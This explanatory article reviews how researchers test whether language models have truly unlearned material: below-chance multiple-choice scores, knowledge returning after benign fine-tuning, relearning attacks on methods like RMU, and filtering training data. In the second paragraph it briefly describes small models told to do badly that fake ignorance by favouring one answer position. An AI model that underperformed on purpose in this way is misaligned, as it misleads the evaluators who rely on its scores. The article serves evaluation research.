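After unlearning, developers often give the model a multiple-choice test. If each question has four options, a model that knows nothing about the subject should get about 25% right. A much lower score is a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid correct answers only if it has some information about which ones are correct. On 1,000 questions, guessing gives about 250 correct answers, and chance will rarely move this by more than 30, so a model with only 100 correct answers has not forgotten the subject.

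*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) notes that psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss. When told to do badly, the small language models it studied tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer. A model that always picks B scores about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread across four options, whatever it knows, so a score at chance doesn't prove ignorance.

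Methods that push a correct answer's probability towards zero can easily produce scores below chance. A model that always ranks the correct answer last contains as much information as one that always ranks it first, just as flipping the sign of a vector keeps all its information. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this "reversible anti-knowledge" and say that an unlearned model should rank the correct answer neither first nor last.

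Their own results may not meet that standard. They trained vision-language models to forget invented people and to reply that they no longer knew the answers. In one Qwen model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these people fell from 49.2% to 1.7%, far below chance. Unless the test counted the model's refusals as errors, the model must have retained information about the right answers. Chen and colleagues also point out that a model trained only to refuse can still pick the correct answer from a list.

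Scores above chance can show that unlearning was incomplete. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested ten questions with their four options in every possible order, for a total of 240 versions. The model answered 94.6% correctly before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards. Results can also depend on how the test determines the model's answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that, after further training, knowledge seemed to return when the test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but much less so when it compared the probabilities of the answers' full text.

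### Knowledge that returns

Unlearned knowledge often comes back when a model trains on something else, an effect researchers call relearning. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that became worse at answering general questions after unlearning a set of news articles. Training it on ordinary instructions to repair this raised its score on knowledge of the articles from 40.2 to 58.1. The instructions were unlikely to contain the news, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights.

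Training on harmless data can bring back some of what a model has unlearned, and how much returns depends on the data. *BLUR* (2025) found that all the harmless data it tried reversed unlearning to some extent, and that data closer to the forgotten material had more effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. If so, developers can't prevent relearning just by keeping a subject out of later training data.

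*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) looked for the cause in networks that store logical clauses. After unlearning, training on unrelated clauses could restore the erased one. The weights moved almost exactly along the line they had followed during the erasure, which random drift would not explain. It is unclear whether large language models behave the same way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a related explanation for RMU. It says RMU mainly changes activations along their most dominant directions, where later training can easily reverse the change.

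As with image generators, a fair test needs a comparison model that never saw the forgotten material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied networks that store facts as links between people, places and things, and gave such a comparison model the same extra training as the unlearned one. The comparison model also recovered some of the missing facts, presumably by inferring them from related ones. Only recovery beyond the comparison model's is evidence that the unlearned model retained knowledge.

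### Leaving text out of the training data

Developers can avoid leftover knowledge by filtering dangerous text out of the data before training. A model that never learned something has nothing to suppress, so researchers use such models as the standard for unlearning. Filtering also removes the need for warnings that may not affect the model. But retraining a large model is expensive, so filtering does little to help with existing models. Li and colleagues add that most users have no influence over a model's original data, and that later fine-tuning can put the dangerous information back in.

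Filtering training data may also work less well for habits than for facts. One reader discussing Negation Neglect said recent research found that removing examples of badly behaved AI has small or mixed effects, while adding examples of good behaviour helps significantly. This may be because a model can infer how to behave badly from many other kinds of text, whereas a rare technical fact may appear in only a few documents.
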